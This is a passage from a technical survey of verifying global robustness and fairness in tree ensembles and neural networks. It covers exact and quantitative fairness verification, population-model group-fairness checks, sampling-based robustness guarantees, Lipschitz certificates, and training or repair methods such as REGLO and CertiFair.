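Devos and colleagues extend the search to pairs of inputs by building two lists of leaves and maximizing the difference between the outputs. An insurer could use this to learn which personal attribute has the largest effect on a customer's score. A large difference does not always change the decision, however. In the loan model, a man always scores 2 points more than a woman with the same income and savings, but the decision changes only in the two unstable boxes. Devos and colleagues did not test pairs that differ in a sensitive feature.

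Veritas has been compared with MERGE, a method from *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019). MERGE relies on the fact that if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point, so checking the leaves in pairs is enough to tell whether a combination of leaves is possible. MERGE gradually combines trees and tightens its bound at each step, but each step is much harder than the one before.

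The main test used boosted ensembles with 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8, and 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets. With 30 seconds per problem, Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as MERGE and always had a better upper bound. On three of the datasets, the gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases. Whether a gap of this size settles a given question depends on how close the output comes to the decision threshold.

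### Complexity and current sizes

For a single tree, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* gives an exact algorithm that checks robustness at an input in time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. For ensembles, the problem is NP-complete. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* that checking fairness can be hard even when every tree has only one test.

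The highest output of such an ensemble is easy to find because each tree tests a single feature, so one can choose the best value for each feature separately. Fairness is harder to verify because it depends on whether the score can come close to the decision threshold. Suppose gender adds 0.5 to a man's score and subtracts 0.5 from a woman's, all other trees contribute whole numbers, and the model approves positive scores. Gender then changes the decision only if the other contributions add up to exactly zero. Deciding whether some combination of feature values makes them add up to zero is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

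Solvers can still handle large ensembles in practice. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) search for two inputs that differ only in chosen features but get different decisions, both with high confidence. Varshney and colleagues do the same. Naik and colleagues explain that a solver can represent an input with one true-or-false variable for each threshold. The variables must be consistent, so if "income is below 3,000 dollars" is true, "income is below 4,000 dollars" must be true too. As in fairness checks for neural networks, the two inputs share the variables for the features that must not differ.

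Ahmad and colleagues expressed these constraints as linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Varshney and colleagues used an improved mixed-integer encoding, which also handles models with more than two classes and can look for pairs that resemble the training data. Their experiments include ensembles with up to 800 trees of depth 8, compared with the 13 trees of Calzavara and colleagues. However, the two methods give different kinds of results. Finding one discriminatory pair with a solver shows that the model is not fair everywhere, but does not show where it is fair. Other recent tools, including the one in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025), measure how much of the input space is affected.

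Engineers can use the same techniques to check other global properties. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) concerns models of how the ground shifts sideways in earthquakes. It represents each ensemble as a nested if-then-else expression, so that an SMT solver can check whether the predictions obey physical rules for all inputs.

### Ensembles designed for verification

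One can train models that are easier to verify instead of building faster verifiers. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced large-spread ensembles, in which thresholds for the same feature in different trees differ by more than twice the largest change an attacker can make.

Suppose one tree splits income at 3,000 dollars and another at 4,000, and an attacker can change income by up to 100 dollars. No applicant is within 100 dollars of both thresholds, so a change in income can affect at most one of the two trees. If the same is true of every feature and every pair of trees, a verifier can check robustness at a given input in polynomial time by analysing each tree separately and then counting how many votes the attacker can change. The three-tree loan model does not meet this condition, because trees 1 and 2 both split income at 4,000 dollars.

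The training algorithm starts with an ordinary ensemble and prunes it until the thresholds are far enough apart. In experiments on public datasets, the resulting models were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, but they were usually more robust and were much faster to verify.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extended the idea to boosted trees, such as those trained with the LightGBM software. The verifier has to add up the changes in different trees, not just count votes. For some kinds of attacker the problem remains NP-hard, but an algorithm can solve it in pseudo-polynomial time, which is fast as long as the numbers involved are not too large.

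Both results concern local robustness. Global fairness can still be hard to check for boosted trees with a large spread. In the subset-sum example above, every tree can test a different feature. No two trees then have thresholds for the same feature, so the ensemble has a large spread for any attacker, but deciding whether it discriminates is still NP-hard.

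## Measuring how much of the input space violates the property

A single counterexample refutes a global property, whether the model violates it in one small region or almost everywhere. Most trained models violate strict global properties somewhere, so this result seldom helps a developer choose between two models or judge whether retraining has made one fairer. Quantitative verification calculates or bounds the share of inputs that satisfy the property.

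### Share by volume and share by probability

The share of inputs that violate a property can be measured by volume or by probability. The volume measure is the size of the region those inputs fill divided by the size of the input domain. The probability measure is the chance that a random member of the population falls in that region. The two are guaranteed to agree only if all inputs are equally likely.

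The loan classifier from the first section discriminates among applicants with low incomes and larger savings. Suppose a second classifier discriminates only among applicants who earn 2,000 to 3,000 dollars and have up to 5,000 dollars in savings, and that 30% of the bank's applicants fit this description.

| Where the classifier discriminates | Share of the volume | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
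| income up to 4,000, savings above 20,000 | 32% | 0.02% |
| income 2,000 to 3,000, savings up to 5,000 | 0.5% | 30% |

The region of inputs that violate the property has 64 times as much volume for the first classifier as for the second, but an input is 1,500 times as likely to fall in the second classifier's region.

Volume also depends on arbitrary choices. If the bank raises the upper limit for savings from 100,000 dollars to a million, the share of the volume where the second classifier violates the property falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, although no decision has changed. Measuring probability instead avoids this problem, but it requires someone to specify a distribution over the inputs.

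### Counting by refinement

*DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes a neural network's fairness score, the share of inputs, by volume, that satisfy strict individual fairness. The tool searches a region for a discriminatory pair. If it proves there is none, it adds the region's volume to the score. If it finds one, it halves the region along a non-sensitive feature and searches both halves. It runs these searches with the exact solver Marabou. Kim and colleagues point out that DeepGemini's published tests stop at networks with around 250 hidden neurons.

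Kim and colleagues' tool, FairQuant, uses bounds that are faster to compute but approximate. It bounds each unit with linear functions of the inputs. As in the five-part analysis of the loan network, it bounds each group's outputs separately and labels each region as fair throughout, unfair throughout or undecided, then splits the undecided regions.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, experience from 0 to 5 years, and gender, so there are 30 pairs of a man and a woman who differ only in gender. FairQuant chooses which feature to split by multiplying the width of each feature's range by an estimate of how strongly the feature affects the output. The result is 2.4 for the interview score and 1.2 for experience, so it splits the interview score. Everyone with a score of 4 or 5 gets an offer, which certifies 12 of the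 30 pairs, or 40%. A second split certifies the pairs with a score of 3, another 20%. The pairs with scores of 1 and 2 are still undecided. Calculating the output for all 30 pairs shows that 24 are fair, so the true share is 80%, and the 60% certified so far is a correct lower bound.

The share that FairQuant records as unfair is also a lower bound, so subtracting it from 100% gives an upper bound on the fair share. This upper bound was of little use for the 25 networks from the Fairify study, because FairQuant recorded 0% as unfair in every one. That is partly because of its stopping rule. After splitting a region 15 times, FairQuant tests up to ten random inputs there, and if one reveals a violation, it leaves the entire region undecided.

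The table shows some of the results, including one of seven further networks that Kim and colleagues trained on COMPAS.

| Network | Hidden units | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | Recorded as unfair by FairQuant | Undecided | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 4 | 300 | 3.7% | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% | 71 s |
| German 3 | 9 | 3.0% | 58.4% | 0% | 41.6% | 7 s |
| German 5 | 124 | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 1 s |
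| Adult 5 | 128 | 0% | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% | 4 min |
| Adult 9 | 12 | 0.6% | 91.1% | 0% | 8.9% | 4 s |
| COMPAS 7 | 10,000 | 0% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% | 101 s |

The number of refuted partitions can mislead. Fairify found a violation in almost every partition of German 3's domain, yet the network is fair on at least 58% of that domain. FairQuant also found nine violations in German 5, which Fairify and PyCT had not settled. However, FairQuant checked fairness with respect to age, while the Fairify results in the earlier section were for sex.

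The COMPAS result is less of an advance in scale than it appears, because the domain is tiny. All the percentages for the seven COMPAS networks are multiples of 1/625, which suggests that the non-sensitive features have only 625 possible combinations. A program could run the network on every pair. On Adult, where that is impossible, FairQuant left most of the domain undecided for several networks with 50 to 200 hidden units.

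### Why refinement gives only lower bounds

In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura generalized the idea behind DeepGemini and FairQuant into a procedure called CegarQuant. It works for any model where a solver can decide whether a region contains a violation. Unlike FairQuant, it never records a region as wholly unfair.

Suppose a model has one non-sensitive feature, which ranges from 0 to 1, and discriminates only between 0.2 and 0.3, so 90% of the range is fair. CegarQuant first splits the range at 0.5 and certifies the upper half as fair. After four rounds of halving, it has certified 87.5% of the range. This lower bound approaches 90% with more rounds, but the procedure also keeps splitting the unfair interval, where it will never certify anything. A user who stops after four rounds knows that at least 87.5% of the inputs are fair, but cannot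 tell whether the remaining 12.5% are mostly fair or mostly unfair.

### Exact shares for tree ensembles

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem for tree ensembles, whose boxes each have a single prediction and confidence. Their tool, BoxQTE, gives an SMT solver a formula that describes two inputs and the leaves they reach in every tree. The formula requires the inputs to differ in a sensitive feature, to be within a given tolerance of each other on the remaining features, and to get opposite decisions. It also requires the first input to have a confidence above κ.

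Each solution is a violating pair of inputs, but BoxQTE uses only the two lists of leaves, which identify a pair of boxes. To calculate which part of the first box violates the property because of the second, it widens the second box's range for each non-sensitive feature by the tolerance and takes the overlap with the first box's range. It then adds a constraint that excludes this pair of boxes and runs the solver again, repeating until no violating pairs are left.

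In the three-tree loan model, for example, one box contains approved men who earn more than 4,000 dollars. Another contains rejected women who earn between 3,000 and 4,000 dollars and have savings of up to 20,000. With a tolerance of 100 dollars on income and none on savings, the overlap consists of men who earn between 4,000 and 4,100 dollars and have savings of up to 20,000. BoxQTE measures this region directly, without making repeated cuts to find its edges.

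It can also report bounds at any time. Let *T* be the volume of the whole domain and *L* the volume of the boxes it has found to have a confidence of κ or less. Let *E* be the volume of the confident boxes it has finished examining, and *U* the violating volume inside them. Then

(E − U)/(T − L) ≤ fair share ≤ (T − L − U)/(T − L).

The lower bound counts all unexamined inputs as unfair, and the upper bound counts them as fair. In the loan example, let incomes go up to 10,000 dollars and savings up to 100,000, with no tolerance and no confidence threshold. The boxes with incomes above 4,000 dollars or savings above 50,000 make up 80% of the domain and are fair, so examining them first gives bounds of 80% and 100%. The next largest region, with incomes up to 3,000 dollars and savings between 20,000 and 50,000, makes up 9% of the domain and is entirely unfair, so examining it lowers the upper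 bound to 91%. When BoxQTE has examined the whole domain, both bounds are 89%.

Zhao and colleagues tested boosted ensembles of 50 trees with depth 3 on five datasets, with a limit of ten minutes for each of 25 problems. Ten problems concerned strict fairness, and the other 15 allowed each numerical feature to differ by 10% of its range. BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25, in 131 seconds on average. Three versions of CegarQuant, which differed in where they cut, found it in 5, 9 and 6 problems respectively.

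The best of these versions cut at the trees' own thresholds. It solved nine of the ten strict problems and was faster than BoxQTE on three of them, so BoxQTE had only a modest advantage on the strict problems. No version of CegarQuant solved any of the problems with a tolerance. One likely reason is that a tolerance places the edges of the violating regions away from the thresholds, and the best version cuts only at the thresholds.

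The exact shares for strict fairness include the following.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Fair share of the domain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | age | 99.64% | 26 s |
| Adult | gender | 100% | under 0.1 s |
| Bank Marketing | age | 91.83% | 102 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 98.54% | 34 s |
| German Credit | age | 99.96% | 27 s |
| German Credit | gender | 97.81% | 31 s |
| Law School | gender | 100% | under 0.1 s |

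The two results of 100% are complete proofs of fairness. They were probably so quick because the trained trees never test gender.

Knowing the violating regions also makes it easy to generate examples of violations. For age in German Credit, only 0.04% of the domain violates fairness. BoxQTE took 32 seconds to complete the verification and sample nearly a million discriminatory inputs from those regions. In an hour, the best of four testing tools found 1,930, and Themis found 12.

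The main limit is the number of pairs of boxes, which rises steeply with the size of the ensemble. Zhao and colleagues report that larger ensembles were not noticeably more accurate on their datasets, but this may not hold on others.

### Group fairness and the population model

All these shares concern individuals, whereas group fairness compares how often different groups get a favourable decision. One version, demographic parity, requires the rates to be similar. Under the 80% rule, a legal guideline in hiring, the rate of job offers for a minority should be at least 80% of the rate for the majority. Another version, equal opportunity, compares the rates only among qualified candidates.

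A rate is an average over people, so it depends on the population as well as the classifier. In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews (2016) therefore verify a decision program together with a population model, a probability distribution over the people the program will be used on. A verifier can then try to prove or refute a statement about the two combined.

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses a simple hiring program as an example. The program makes an offer to anyone who went to a top-five college or has more than five years of experience. In the population model, college rank is normally distributed with mean 25 and standard deviation 10 for both genders. Years of experience are also normally distributed, with mean 15 for men and 10 for women, and standard deviation 5 for both.

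About 2.3% of candidates come from the top five colleges. Of the rest, 97.7% of men and 84.1% of women have enough experience. The offer rates are therefore

- men: 0.023 + 0.977 × 0.977 ≈ 0.978
- women: 0.023 + 0.977 × 0.841 ≈ 0.845

The ratio is 0.86, so the program satisfies the 80% rule. If women had eight years of experience on average instead of ten, their offer rate would be 0.73 and the ratio 0.75, so the same program would violate the rule.

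### FairSquare and VeriFair

For this program, the candidates who get an offer fill two boxes, and multiplying probabilities gives the exact rates. A neural network's decision regions usually have slanted edges, so no finite set of boxes can fill them exactly. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) introduced FairSquare, which uses an SMT solver to find boxes that lie entirely within such a region, then adds up their probabilities under the population model. The sum is a lower bound on the region's probability. Doing the same for everything outside the region and subtracting that sum from 1 gives an upper bound.

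FairSquare expresses the ratio between the groups using four probabilities, such as the probability that a person is a qualified member of the minority and gets an offer. It needs a lower and an upper bound on each, so it tracks eight sums and adds a box to each sum in every round. It can stop long before the bounds meet. In the hiring example, it is enough to show that at least 82% of women and at most 98% of men get offers, because the ratio must then be at least 0.83.

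FairSquare's result is a proof, given the population model, but its method is slow. According to Bastani and colleagues, the largest neural network in FairSquare's benchmark had 37 parameters. Their tool, VeriFair, draws random people from the population model, runs the classifier on them and estimates the rates. The user chooses an error probability Δ, and VeriFair's answer, "fair" or "unfair", is correct with probability at least 1 − Δ.

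VeriFair keeps sampling until the estimated ratio is clearly above or below 0.8. Ordinary margins of error are not valid here, because they assume a sample size chosen in advance, and each additional check of the estimate is another chance to stop on a misleading result. VeriFair instead uses adaptive concentration inequalities, which give margins of error that hold at all sample sizes at once. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, VeriFair may never stop. Otherwise it finishes with probability 1, provided that the majority's rate is not zero.

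Bastani and colleagues set Δ, the probability of error, to 10^−10, which requires fewer extra samples than one might expect. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a fixed sample size, estimating a rate to within *t* takes ln(2/Δ)/(2t²) samples. For a margin of one percentage point, that is about 18,000 samples at Δ = 5% and 119,000 at Δ = 10^−10, only 6.4 times as many. Making the margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples.

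Like other sampling methods, VeriFair can handle large models. It took 697 seconds to check a network that classifies hand-drawn sketches and has about 16 million parameters. Sampling works well for group fairness because group fairness concerns averages, which a few unusual people barely affect.

The figure of 10^−10 covers only bad luck in sampling, not the possibility that the population model is wrong, which is far more likely in most applications.

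### Justicia and a ratio that depends on the model

*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) calculates each group's approval rate with stochastic satisfiability. Unlike an ordinary satisfiability solver, a stochastic one can assign each variable a probability of being true and calculate the probability that a logical formula holds. If the formula describes the inputs that a classifier approves, that probability is the approval rate.

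Their example is a decision tree for health insurance that tests fitness and income but not age. It approves fit people with an income score of at least 0.29, and other people with an income score of at least 0.69. If the probabilities of passing the three tests are *f*, *i* and *j*, the approval rate is

f·i + (1 − f)·j.

People aged 40 or over are less fit in this population but have higher incomes. The table shows the result once with separate probabilities for each age group and once with the same overall probabilities for both groups.

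| Population model | Age group | f | i | j | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate probabilities | under 40 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| separate probabilities | 40 or over | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| same for both groups | under 40 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| same for both groups | 40 or over | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

With separate probabilities, the ratio between the groups is 0.26, far below 0.8. With shared probabilities it is 1, and the tree looks perfectly fair. The second model is wrong because it ignores the link between age and fitness. (Ghosh and colleagues give 0.18 for the older group, apparently because they cut off the decimals.)

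Because the tree never tests age, it is also free of causal discrimination, and BoxQTE would report a fair share of 100%. Whether the tree is unfair therefore depends on the definition of fairness used, and a perfect score under one definition does not guarantee fairness under the other.

Justicia can handle groups defined by several features, such as race and sex together. Checking every group separately becomes slow because ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups. Ghosh and colleagues also use the solver to search directly for the group with the highest or lowest approval rate. The first version of this faster search uses the same probabilities for all groups, so it would miss the bias in the insurance example.

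### Robustness for most inputs, with high probability

Sampling can also support a weaker form of global robustness. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the one-sided confidence property, with threshold κ and distance ρ, by allowing a small share of inputs to violate it.

The method draws random inputs and records the network's confidence on each one, along with the distance to the nearest input with a different class. The distance comes from an existing local verifier or attack algorithm. Each input then becomes a point on a plane, however many pixels it has. For a given ρ and κ, the counterexamples are the points in one corner of the plane, where the distance is below ρ and the confidence is at least κ.

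A large enough sample will probably contain a point from every such corner that has a probability of at least α. Learning theorists call a sample with this property an α-net. A sample of size *n* is an α-net with probability at least 1 − β if

n ≥ 2/(α·ln 2) · (ln(1/β) + 2·ln(2n) − ln(1 − e^(−αn/8))).

Since *n* appears on both sides, the smallest *n* that satisfies the formula has to be found numerically. The factor 2 before ln(2n) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the corners, a measure of how flexibly they can separate points. The formula does not include the size of the network, the number of pixels or the number of classes.

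For α = 0.0001 and β = 0.005, the formula gives 989,534 inputs. For a single property chosen in advance, the argument behind the 3/n rule would require only about 53,000 tests, all without violations. The larger sample covers all values of ρ and κ at once, so users can choose them after seeing the results.

The guarantee concerns confident inputs, which may be rare. If only 1% of inputs reach a confidence of κ, a failure rate of 0.01% among all inputs could be a failure rate of 1% among the confident ones. Blohm and colleagues therefore use the same sample to find confidence levels that at least a share *p* of inputs reaches, which can also go wrong with probability β. The full statement is that, with probability at least 1 − 2β, the following holds for all these levels: if the sample contains no counterexample for ρ and κ, then

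P(distance < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < α/p.

With p = 0.01, the million samples show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of the inputs the model classifies confidently fail. A proof of global robustness would rule out all failures, without the risk of an unlucky sample.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the method measures the distance from a sample to the nearest input with a different class. An attack algorithm may miss that input and report a distance that is too large. A sound local verifier avoids this error but takes longer, so Blohm and colleagues used only 31,635 samples with it, which raised the limit on failures to 5%. With an attack, they could check ordinarily trained networks of 9.5 million parameters in 39 minutes and networks of that size trained for robustness in about five hours.

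### When the samples come from the wrong distribution

Blohm and colleagues prove that a weaker form of the guarantee still holds when the distribution changes. If the total variation distance between the sampled and the real distribution is Λ, the limit becomes (α + Λ)/(p − Λ). With the values above, a distance of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to about 12%. At 0.005 the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

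This matters for Blohm and colleagues' own experiments, because they did not have a million independent images. Instead, they added random noise to images from a validation set, which they acknowledge may not represent the true distribution. The resulting limits held on a separate test set in 211 of 230 trials. They failed in the other 19, or 8%, compared with a guaranteed failure rate of 1%. Two combinations of network and training method accounted for 14 of these failures, and Blohm and colleagues suggest that unrepresentative validation data caused many of the 14. Without those two combinations, the limits failed in 5 of 180 trials, or 2.8%. The method therefore predicted the networks' behaviour fairly well, but the experiments do not show that the guarantee strictly holds.

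*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objects to any use of sampling to decide robustness, because a sample can miss the points where robustness fails. The guarantee of Blohm and colleagues allows for such points and limits their probability, so this objection does not refute it.

Other sampling methods weaken the property in different ways. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* bounds the probability that a random change to a random input alters the prediction. This bound suits sensor noise better than deliberate attacks, because attackers don't choose changes at random. *PROSAC* (2025) gives statistical guarantees about a model's performance under specified attacks. It found that vision transformers were generally more robust than the older ResNet image classifiers. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*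 (2024) measures the risk of failure around some sampled inputs and fits a linear model to predict that risk from the network's margins, so its result also depends on how accurate those predictions are.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe, as FairSquare does. The user supplies the safety condition and the input distribution, and the range is only as accurate as that distribution. The method uses samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs to build regression trees, which divide the input space into regions. It then identifies regions that are safe or unsafe throughout, and refines the others in an order that takes their probability into account. The samples only guide the division, so an unlucky sample cannot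 make the range wrong.

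## Training and repairing models so that a global property can be proved

Ordinary training seldom produces a network that a verifier can prove robust or fair everywhere. At least 24 of the 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan collected are unfair, and SABRE left 61% of its robustness problems unsolved. Developers can instead choose an architecture that makes the proof easy, add the property to the training objective, or change the weights of a trained network. Some of these methods guarantee the property for every input, but others guarantee it only around chosen samples.

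### The Lipschitz certificate

Let F(x) be the list of logits that a network computes for an input *x*, and suppose that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean distance. If the input moves by at most ε, the list of logits moves by at most L·ε. The class changes only if a rival's logit overtakes the winner's.

Suppose the winner's logit falls by *a* and the rival's rises by *b*. The gap between them shrinks by a + b, while the list of logits moves by at least √(a² + b²). For a given movement, a + b is largest when a = b, and it is then √2 times the movement. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·ε, so the class cannot change if

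gap > √2·L·ε.

For example, if the two highest logits are 5 and 2 and L = 2, a change of ε = 1 can shrink the gap of 3 by at most 2.83, so the class stays the same. Dividing the gap by √2·L gives the certified radius, here 1.06. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version for other distance measures. Because *L* covers the whole input space, a developer computes it once and can then certify any input with a single run of the network.

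A good value for *L* is hard to find. The usual method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input, and a ReLU layer's constant is 1. The product is always a valid upper bound on the network's constant, but it can be far too high.

Suppose one linear layer multiplies the first feature by 10 and the second by 0.1, and after a ReLU layer, another linear layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. The network returns both features unchanged if they are positive, and its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Each linear layer has a norm of 10, so the product of the norms is 100. For a gap of 3, using this product instead of the true constant reduces the certified radius from 2.12 to 0.021. The product equals the true constant only if the direction that one layer stretches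 most is also the one that the next layer stretches most.

Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so each has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and the product of these constants is also 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train such layers directly. An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality, so they update the weights by multiplying them by a small rotation. They approximate this rotation to save time, and once per pass through the training data they replace each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

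They also had to replace the convolutions that image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it merely shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels.

### What holds for all inputs and what depends on the test set

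No value of *L* makes a non-constant classifier robust everywhere, but Leino and colleagues use the certificates to obtain a global guarantee by adding an abstain class. If the network abstains wherever its certified radius is below ε/2, any two inputs that it does classify and that are at most ε apart get the same label, however unusual the inputs are.

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Researchers combine how often the network answers and how often it is right in one estimate, certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and can certify at a given radius. Because this estimate comes from a sample, it may not hold if the population changes. The network may then abstain more often or make more mistakes, but the global guarantee still holds.

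Globally robust networks can classify handwritten digits accurately. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined a globally robust MNIST network with 98.40% accuracy. A certifier verified a copy of this network with altered biases, which barely affect the certificates, as robust at a radius of 0.3 on 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. If the copy abstained on the other 4.5%, it would be globally robust for distances up to 0.6, provided that rounding errors in its calculations are negligible.

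Making a network provably robust lowers its accuracy more when the images are harder to classify. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes a method that makes a network's most sensitive units linear, which lowers its local Lipschitz constants. The paper reports that on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised verified accuracy from 1.8% to 25.5% for pixel changes of up to 2/255. Ordinary accuracy fell from 53.3% to 43.5%. The proofs are local to the test images, so they give no guarantee for other images.

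Size is no longer the main obstacle for networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues trained models with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. On the large ImageNet photo dataset, the new models improved certified robust accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. By comparison, TwoSafe's full-domain proofs covered networks with at most 500 hidden units.

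A Euclidean radius of 1 is small for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.0026, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. An attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels only by changing the others less.

### Alternating between training and counterexample search

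Spam and malware classifiers face attackers who choose their inputs, so guarantees that hold only near test examples are of limited use. In 2021, Chen and colleagues introduced a training method for such classifiers that alternates between a booster and a fixer. Fu, Wang and colleagues explain in *REGLO* (2024) that the method uses counterexamples to repeatedly train and repair a classifier similar to a decision tree until the classifier satisfies the required global properties.

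Tree-like models suit this approach because one counterexample represents many bad pairs of inputs. Suppose a classifier adds up the values of the leaves that an input reaches, and a verifier finds two nearby inputs with very different scores. Requiring their scores to be close is a linear constraint on the leaf values. Retraining under this constraint removes the violation for all pairs of inputs that reach the same leaves. If the trees' thresholds stay fixed, there are only finitely many combinations of leaves, so the search can end with a proof for the whole domain, but the classifier has no global guarantee until it does.

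Fu and colleagues ran this method on three datasets and compared it with REGLO, their own method for repairing trained neural networks. The property was that the score changes by at most ε when the features change by at most δ. One of the datasets covers cryptojacking, in which websites secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

| Dataset | δ | ε | Booster and fixer: accuracy | Time | REGLO: accuracy | Time |
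|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | 0.2 | 0.1 | 98.1% | 139 min | 98.2% | 3 s |
| Twitter spam accounts | 0.1 | 5 | 92.2%, property not satisfied | over 24 h | 93.1% | 3.5 min |
| Twitter spam links | 1.5 | 10 | 96.5% | 130 min | 98.6% | 8.7 min |

Fu and colleagues say the older method lowers accuracy by up to 7.54%, but that figure is the difference in the share of spam accounts detected (87.1% against 94.6%). The older method also flagged far fewer legitimate accounts (2.3% against 9.2%), so the difference in accuracy was only 0.9 points.

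The property may be weak. If the scores are log-odds, as in many boosted tree models, a change of 5 can move the estimated probability of spam from 8% to 92%. An attacker could then evade a filter that satisfies the property.

### REGLO's smallest weight change

REGLO relies on the fact that if the outputs for two nearby inputs differ by more than the bound allows, the gradient must be large somewhere between those inputs. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region, a set of inputs that activate the same hidden units. An exact solver can list the regions where the gradient is too large.

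REGLO then computes the smallest adjustment to the last layer's weights that brings the output change in those regions within the limit. This adjustment leaves the regions in place but can make others too steep. REGLO therefore repeats the search, keeping all earlier constraints, until no region is too steep.

Fu and colleagues prove that this process ends for every network built from piecewise-linear functions, and that the repaired network satisfies the property for all inputs in the domain. Their proof that a repair always exists relies on the option of setting every last-layer weight to zero, which makes the network constant, so it doesn't show that a useful repair exists.

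The loan network shows what a repair can do to decisions. Its score is max(0, x + g − 4) − 1, with income *x* in thousands of dollars. Suppose a change of 100 dollars may alter the score by at most 0.05. Where the hidden unit is active, the score changes by 0.1, so the repair halves the last layer's weight:

y = 0.5·max(0, x + g − 4) − 1.

Men now need more than 5,000 dollars instead of 4,000, and women more than 6,000 instead of 5,000. The score satisfies the new bound, but the gap between men and women is still 1,000 dollars. If the repair had also changed the constant from −1 to −0.5, every original decision would have stayed the same.

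Whether a network meets a limit on the change in score thus depends on the scale of its scores. This affects REGLO's main fairness experiment, which set a limit of 0.01 on how much age could change the output of a German Credit network. Repair lowered the proven upper bound on this change from 12.5 to 0.29, while accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.6%. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 1,250 would have lowered the bound to 0.01 without changing any decision.

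In the experiment, Fu and colleagues also did not carry out the full search that the global theorem requires. They found steep areas by random sampling and repaired 30 of them, so the guarantee covers only those areas. An attack on the repaired network still found an output change of 0.028, almost three times the limit, although they report a violation rate of 0.0% among sampled pairs.

On a network for German traffic signs, they required the output to change by at most 0.5 and considered only a box around the middle of one class's pixel values. For the three classes they report, repairing the ordinarily trained network reduced the proven bound from over 230 to between 2.3 and 7.6, and accuracy fell from 98.1% to between 90.9% and 97.4%. None of the repaired networks was proved to meet the 0.5 limit.

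### CertiFair's penalty for unfairness

CertiFair, the tool of Khedr and Shoukry, can also influence training. Its global fairness regulariser is a penalty on the largest difference in output between two similar people anywhere in the domain:

max |f(x) − f(x′)| over all similar pairs x, x′.

This maximum is too hard to compute during training, so Khedr and Shoukry penalise an upper bound on it. They prove that if this bound reaches zero, the network is fair for all inputs. However, the bound covers all pairs of people, including those who have nothing in common, so it can reach zero only if the network gives everyone the same output. For any useful network, the guarantee must therefore come from running CertiFair's verifier after training. The verifier proves fairness in each partition where it finds no counterexample, so the guarantee is global only if it succeeds in every partition.

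The table shows the results of training with this penalty. The ordinary networks, described earlier, passed in between 2% and 47% of the partitions.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy, other features identical | Partitions certified | Accuracy, numerical features may differ slightly | Partitions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 82.3% | 97.9% | 82.3% | 100% |
| German Credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 92.6% | 73.0% | 95.1% |
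| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 100% | 65.1% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.6% | 84.9% | 70.1% | 79.9% | 51.9% |

Numerical features with a tolerance cannot change the decision in a certified partition, so the 100% for Adult means that this network's decisions depend only on categorical features such as occupation. Ignoring age and working hours apparently reduces accuracy only slightly on this dataset.

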